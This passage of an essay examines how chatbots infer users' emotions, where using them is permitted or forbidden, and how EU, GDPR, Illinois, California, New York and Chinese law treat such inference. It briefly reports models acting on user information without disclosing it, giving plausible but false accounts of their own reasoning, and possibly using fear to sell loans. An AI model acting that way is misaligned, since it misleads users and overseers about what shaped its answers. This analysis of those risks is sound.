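A more thorough removal might succeed, but it would probably damage other abilities. The words that reveal worry also reveal the deadline and the landlord's power over the tenant, both of which the model needs to write the email. The model would also be worse at recognising a suicidal message.

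An instruction in the chat can't perform this kind of removal. If it comes after the landlord message, it can't change the activations on the message's words, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. If it comes first, it can change them, but the model must still process the same words with a network that learned to track writers' feelings because doing so helps predict text. The instruction can at most change what the model does with the inferred emotion.

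Ignoring an emotion means that the answer doesn't depend on it. For a price, the condition is

P(price | message, worry high) = P(price | message, worry low)

where the message stays fixed and only the model's representation of worry changes. A model could meet this condition for prices while still adjusting its tone. Ignoring is therefore a property of particular decisions, and researchers can test it with the same comparisons they would use for the flu question. Gemini's salary advice, which barely varied with the income it attributed to the user, came close to this. For most purposes, ignoring is what someone who says "don't guess how I feel" could reasonably demand.

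Not mentioning the emotion is the easiest to achieve and the least valuable. Suppose the chatbot stops saying "You sound worried" but still writes more pleading emails for people who sound worried. The email looks ordinary to the tenant, who sends it without knowing that a calmer-sounding person would have got a firmer one. The remark, though irritating, was the tenant's only sign that the chatbot had made an assumption.

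Training could produce this result by accident. If the people who rate replies dislike comments about their mood, training will reward a model for leaving them out. But it won't teach the model to stop using the mood, because the raters can't see when it does. The study by Zhong and colleagues shows that a model can use information about a user without mentioning it, since Claude's answers shifted with the user's identity even though its reasoning rarely referred to it.

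Asking the model doesn't reliably reveal the influence either. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own answers. This makes it hard for any model to meet OpenAI's requirement to explain fully and correctly how it used context. KIberblick suggests that companies ask the model why it personalised an answer, but this would show only that the model can give a plausible reason. A better check is to change the user's apparent mood in the prompt and compare the answers.

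Even so, a chatbot shouldn't announce every adjustment. Mowshowitz summarises the new Spec as telling models to integrate context "silently or naturally" when possible, which is often polite. Users don't need to be told that a reply is short because they seemed tired. Silence becomes a problem when the adjustment changes something the user would want to decide, such as whether to beg in the email.

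### Dividing permitted uses from forbidden ones

One way to combine the three positions is to let inferred emotion change a reply's tone, its order and the help it offers, but not its facts, its prices or its attempts to persuade the user. Users can usually see a change in tone, order or help, and they can decline the help or ask for a different tone, so a mistake does little harm. They can't see that someone else got a different fact or a lower price, and persuasion works partly by changing the judgement they would need to resist it.

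For a tenant who seems worried, the division might work like this:

| Part of the reply | With a worried tenant, the chatbot may | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Use short, calm sentences | Sound alarmed to keep the tenant talking |
| Order | Put the email before the legal background | Put an urgent warning where the tenant may miss it |
| Offers of help | Mention a tenants' advice line | Present an advertisement as advice |
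| Facts | Explain the tenant's rights more simply | Say an eviction is less likely than it is |
| Prices | Quote the normal price for a paid letter service | Charge more because the tenant seems desperate |
| Persuasion | Give reasons for and against sending the email today | Use the tenant's fear to sell a loan |

The ban on persuasion covers only attempts to persuade the user. The tenant has asked for an email that persuades the landlord, so the model should write one, using a pleading tone if the tenant wants that.

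The permitted uses also need limits. Training models to be warmer made some of them less accurate with sad users, so changing a chatbot's tone can also change the facts it gives. Tone can also persuade. Kirk and colleagues cite research showing that people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so a chatbot could use a gentle tone to make users more receptive to a product recommendation. A company should therefore test whether its chatbot's facts and recommendations stay the same when its tone changes.

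### Cases that strain the division

Suppose the tenant pastes in the landlord's latest letter, which mentions a court hearing tomorrow morning that the tenant doesn't seem to have noticed. The chatbot has to mention the hearing before it writes the email. If it put the hearing last, the tenant might copy the email and close the window without reading further, and the effect would be the same as hiding the hearing. Inferred emotion may affect the order of a reply, so a model may delay bad news to present it more gently, but not past the point where the user needs it to act.

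A chatbot should let news wait when the user asks it to, because it is then following a stated wish instead of an inferred mood. For example, someone might paste in a hospital letter and write, "Just tell me when the appointment is. I can't face the rest today." If the letter tells them to stop taking a medicine tonight, though, the chatbot should at least say that the letter contains something urgent.

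Dangerous information is a harder case. A pharmacy student and someone who seems suicidal might both ask how much paracetamol is fatal. Most people would want the chatbot to answer them differently, so an inferred emotion would change which facts the user gets. The rule about facts can still hold if it forbids false statements and hidden omissions but allows open refusals. The chatbot could ask the second user whether they are safe and say that it won't discuss doses.

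That exception could easily grow. A chatbot might decide that a worried tenant is too fragile to hear how often tenants lose in court and refuse to tell them for their own good, which is the paternalism OpenAI warns about. It seems right to limit the exception to serious physical danger and to make the model say that it is withholding something, so that the user can object or look elsewhere.

The same danger makes the rule about persuasion hard to follow. When someone is planning suicide, a chatbot should urge them to call a helpline, not just list reasons for and against calling, and it would be doing so because of their emotional state. Even a well-informed user may not endorse this at the time, though many would be grateful later. It is reasonable to give more weight to the future self in this case, because the user may not survive the present choice. Very few of the choices people discuss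 with chatbots are like this, and the tenant's choice about an email is not one of them.

Selling to desperate people is hard to judge because many honest businesses do it, including plumbers called out to burst pipes. If the tenant writes that they need £400 by Friday and asks about loans, a lender's chatbot may describe its loans, at the price it would quote anyone, with the risks as prominent as the benefits. The tenant has stated the need, so the chatbot doesn't have to exploit an inference. It would be different if the chatbot inferred fear from a message about something else and chose that moment to mention a loan. The price and the facts might be the same as for a calm customer, but the timing would be a form of persuasion. Monteiro and colleagues' participants would probably object to this too, given how uncomfortable they were with advertisers using inferences about them.

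The rule also applies to discounts, even when they are meant kindly. If a phone company's chatbot waived late fees for customers who sound distressed, people who hide their distress would pay more than people who show it, and customers would soon learn to sound upset. Customers whose writing the model misreads, perhaps because of their dialect or first language, would also lose out. The company could instead have the chatbot tell every late payer about a hardship waiver, and explain it first to those who sound worried. Customers could then get the waiver by describing their circumstances, whether or not the chatbot had detected their distress.

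## Checking what the law forbids and requires

Suppose a company runs a text-only chatbot that adopts a gentler tone when a user seems sad and alerts a human reviewer when it detects a risk of suicide. Some laws restrict inferring people's emotions, while others require providers to notice when a user is suicidal. Which laws apply depends on where the user is, how old they are and what kind of service the company offers. Apart from European data protection law, all the laws discussed here took effect in 2025 or later, so courts have had little time to interpret them.

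### Biometric data in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. A system that uses only what a message says falls outside the definition.

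The lawmakers were mainly worried about cameras and microphones. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes companies that claim to assess employees' mental states from biometric data. The Act's preamble criticises such systems for limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues raised the same three objections about faces. All three also apply to text, so they don't justify treating text differently. A better justification is that people choose their words, while a camera can record an expression they never meant to show. But this is less convincing when a model infers worry from a message that doesn't mention it.

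Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Although the ban doesn't mention biometric data, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret it as covering only such data. The law firm CMS reports that the guidelines exclude inferring emotions from written text. Inferring them from keystrokes is covered, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The ban therefore prohibits an employer from using AI to detect anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but not from the words.

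The guidelines that exclude text from the ban are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. A court could therefore read the ban as covering text, though the preamble's focus on biometric data makes this less likely.

If the guidelines are right, an employer could score messages to its HR chatbot for unhappiness without breaching the ban. The Act's duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them relies on the same definition, so it doesn't cover text-only inference either. However, systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour count as high-risk whatever data they use. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as employment. The proposal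 left the emotion ban in place. The high-risk rules may already bind an employer, depending on what happened to that proposal.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban covers text, and it applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A lender's chatbot that pushed a ruinous loan on a tenant facing eviction could breach it, because the tenant's vulnerability is economic. Temporary sadness isn't on the list, though long-term depression might count as a disability. A separate ban on manipulative techniques protects people without a listed vulnerability, but it also requires significant harm.

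### When inferred mental health counts as health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that a practice the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR treats data about mental health as sensitive if they reveal something about a person's health. Companies may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

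Inferred information can be sensitive too. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data are sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive information from them. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that this applies even if the information is incorrect or the company didn't want it. A label that wrongly marks a user as suicidal is therefore as sensitive as a correct one.

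Neither case was about moods, so the boundary between a mood and a health condition remains unclear. A note that a user seemed sad on Tuesday is personal data but probably not health data. A year of such notes might be health data, because a long run of low moods can suggest depression. A suicide-risk score is almost certainly health data. A message in which a user describes their own suicidal thoughts is health data even if no one infers anything from it.

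This makes the reviewer's role hard to justify legally. The GDPR allows companies to process health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Most users who can type a message can also consent. A company could ask for explicit consent in advance, but accepting general terms of use wouldn't be enough. To send reviewers alerts about users who don't give explicit consent, it would need another exception, such as a national law on protecting people at risk.

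### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* clearly covers text, unlike the EU's workplace ban. It bars licensed therapists from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. It also bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act's list of licensed professionals includes psychologists, social workers and counsellors but not physicians, so the ban on detecting emotions doesn't seem to apply to psychiatrists.

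That ban applies to licensed professionals, not chatbot companies in general, and the Act exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A general chatbot that comforts a sad user is probably outside the Act, as long as the company doesn't present it as a therapist. A mental-health chatbot such as Ash is at greater risk of falling under the Act, because the Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes empathy in response to distress in a clinical or professional setting.

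An Illinois therapist probably can't use AI to flag suicidal thoughts in session transcripts, because the state bars therapists from using AI to detect mental states, which presumably include suicidal thoughts. Yet other states require chatbot companies to detect such thoughts. The difference makes some sense, because a therapist's client already has a trained person listening and a chatbot's user may have nobody. But a therapist may not know that a client is suicidal. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist didn't, though a tool that read only their sessions might have missed it too.

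### Companion chatbots in California and New York

California and New York require providers of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. The table compares their laws with the one in Illinois.

| | Illinois therapy law | New York companion law | California SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Licensed therapists and anyone offering therapy | Chatbots designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | Chatbots capable of meeting users' social needs |
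| Detecting emotion or distress | Therapists may not let AI do it | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm | A crisis referral if a user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| In force since | 1 August 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| Who enforces it | The state regulator | The attorney general | Injured users, through the courts |

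New York's law is narrower than California's. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) counts a system as a companion only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for productivity or research. California's definition, in *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), depends on what a chatbot can do. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video-game bots that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user. A general assistant that users confide in could therefore be a companion in California but not in New York.

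New York's law, unlike the EU's, expressly includes text in its definition of "emotional recognition algorithms". But it uses the term only to help define an AI companion, and it doesn't restrict inferring emotion.

Both laws refer to what a user expresses, so they clearly cover "I want to kill myself" but may not cover "It won't matter after Friday anyway", which a company could argue expresses nothing about suicide. New York requires "reasonable efforts" at detection, and California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but neither sets a minimum detection rate. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This count won't show how many people they missed, and a company could raise it by lowering its threshold for issuing a referral.

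Federal opposition may affect these laws. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't itself override state laws, as an act of Congress could.

### Rules for minors from 2027

Both states have passed stricter laws for minors, but the main duties have not yet taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets a start date of 1 January 2027, although Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June. The law covers most general chatbots and also protects adults whose age the company hasn't checked. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation.

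The law forbids a chatbot from bringing up a minor's emotions unprompted, beyond responding directly to what the minor wrote. If a 16-year-old sends the landlord message, replying "You sound worried" could break this rule. Using a gentler tone without commenting on the emotion probably wouldn't. The rule may therefore encourage companies to use an inferred emotion without telling the teenager.

It could also make a crisis harder to handle. If the teenager adds that nothing will matter after Friday, a good reply might ask whether they are thinking of suicide, but a company could worry that this counts as an unsolicited question about emotions. The new law explicitly preserves the existing duty to detect and address suicidal thoughts, which should help, but that duty applies only to companion chatbots.

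The new law also bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that is more than twelve hours old or comes from a previous session, with no exception for safety. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of serious risk from one conversation to the next, would seem to break this rule if ChatGPT used them with a minor in New York.

California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, avoids this problem. It turns off memory between conversations for children by default, but doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But under the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), a company that finds a credible and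 imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. If the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

SB 1119 also restricts some of the uses of emotion that people find most objectionable. Companies may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target advertising, though they may show ads related to a product the child has expressed interest in. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

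### China's rules on human-like services

China's draft rules of December 2025 went further than any of these American laws. Under the draft, providers were to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. If a user explicitly proposed suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

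Five government agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, on 10 April 2026. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 15 July. They are binding, despite being called interim.

The agencies narrowed the rules' scope after the draft. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法* (2025), covered human-like services that interact emotionally with users through text, images, audio or video. The final version, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers only continuous emotional interaction. A companion that chats every evening is clearly covered, but an assistant that occasionally softens its tone may not be.

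Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the duties in the final rules. A provider can hardly prevent addiction without estimating how dependent its users are. But the draft's duties to assess emotions and have a person take over need to be checked against the final text before they are treated as current law. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the legal scholars 董 and 汪 criticise the final rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding users' mental state.

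### Applying the laws to one chatbot

The table shows how the laws in force in December 2026 apply to each step of the text-only chatbot. It omits China's laws because they depend on whether the chatbot offers continuous emotional interaction. The American duties apply only if the chatbot counts as a companion.

| Step | Main restrictions | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the user's sadness | None specific to the inference | Nobody |
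| The chatbot softens its tone | EU bans on manipulation and exploitation, if significant harm is likely | Nobody |
| A classifier scores the risk of suicide | GDPR; Illinois, if a therapist uses it | New York requires detection, and California in effect does too |
| The chatbot shows a helpline | None specific to helplines | New York and California |
| A reviewer reads the conversation | GDPR | Neither New York nor California |

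The law barely regulates the gentler tone, provided the company doesn't use it to exploit anyone. Neither American companion law requires human review, and European law makes it hard to justify without consent. A company that wanted the same system everywhere might therefore have to make human review opt-in, much as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact.

None of these laws clearly covers an inference that stays inside the model. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose, so even a voice chatbot might not meet the definition if it inferred a user's fear only as a by-product of answering.

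Illinois's ban on detecting emotions seems broader, but the same Act lets therapists use AI to prepare notes from recorded sessions if the client consents in writing. Any capable language model that reads a session transcript will probably represent the client's emotions internally. If that counted as detecting them, the permission would be almost useless, so "detect" presumably means reporting an emotion or acting on it.

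The GDPR comes closest, because it covers all processing of personal data, including the model's computations on a message. It is less clear whether the sadness encoded in a model's activations is a separate piece of information about the user. The Meta ruling suggests that a company can't avoid the rules by saying it never wanted the information. On the other hand, the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, and nobody can learn the user's mood from them without a tool such as a probe.

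The law is much clearer if the company runs a probe and stores "sad, 0.8" beside a user's name, because the company then holds personal data that the user can ask to see. If the readings build up over time, they may also count as health data. A company that measures what its model infers about users therefore takes on legal duties that it might avoid by not measuring, even if the model treats those users the same either way.
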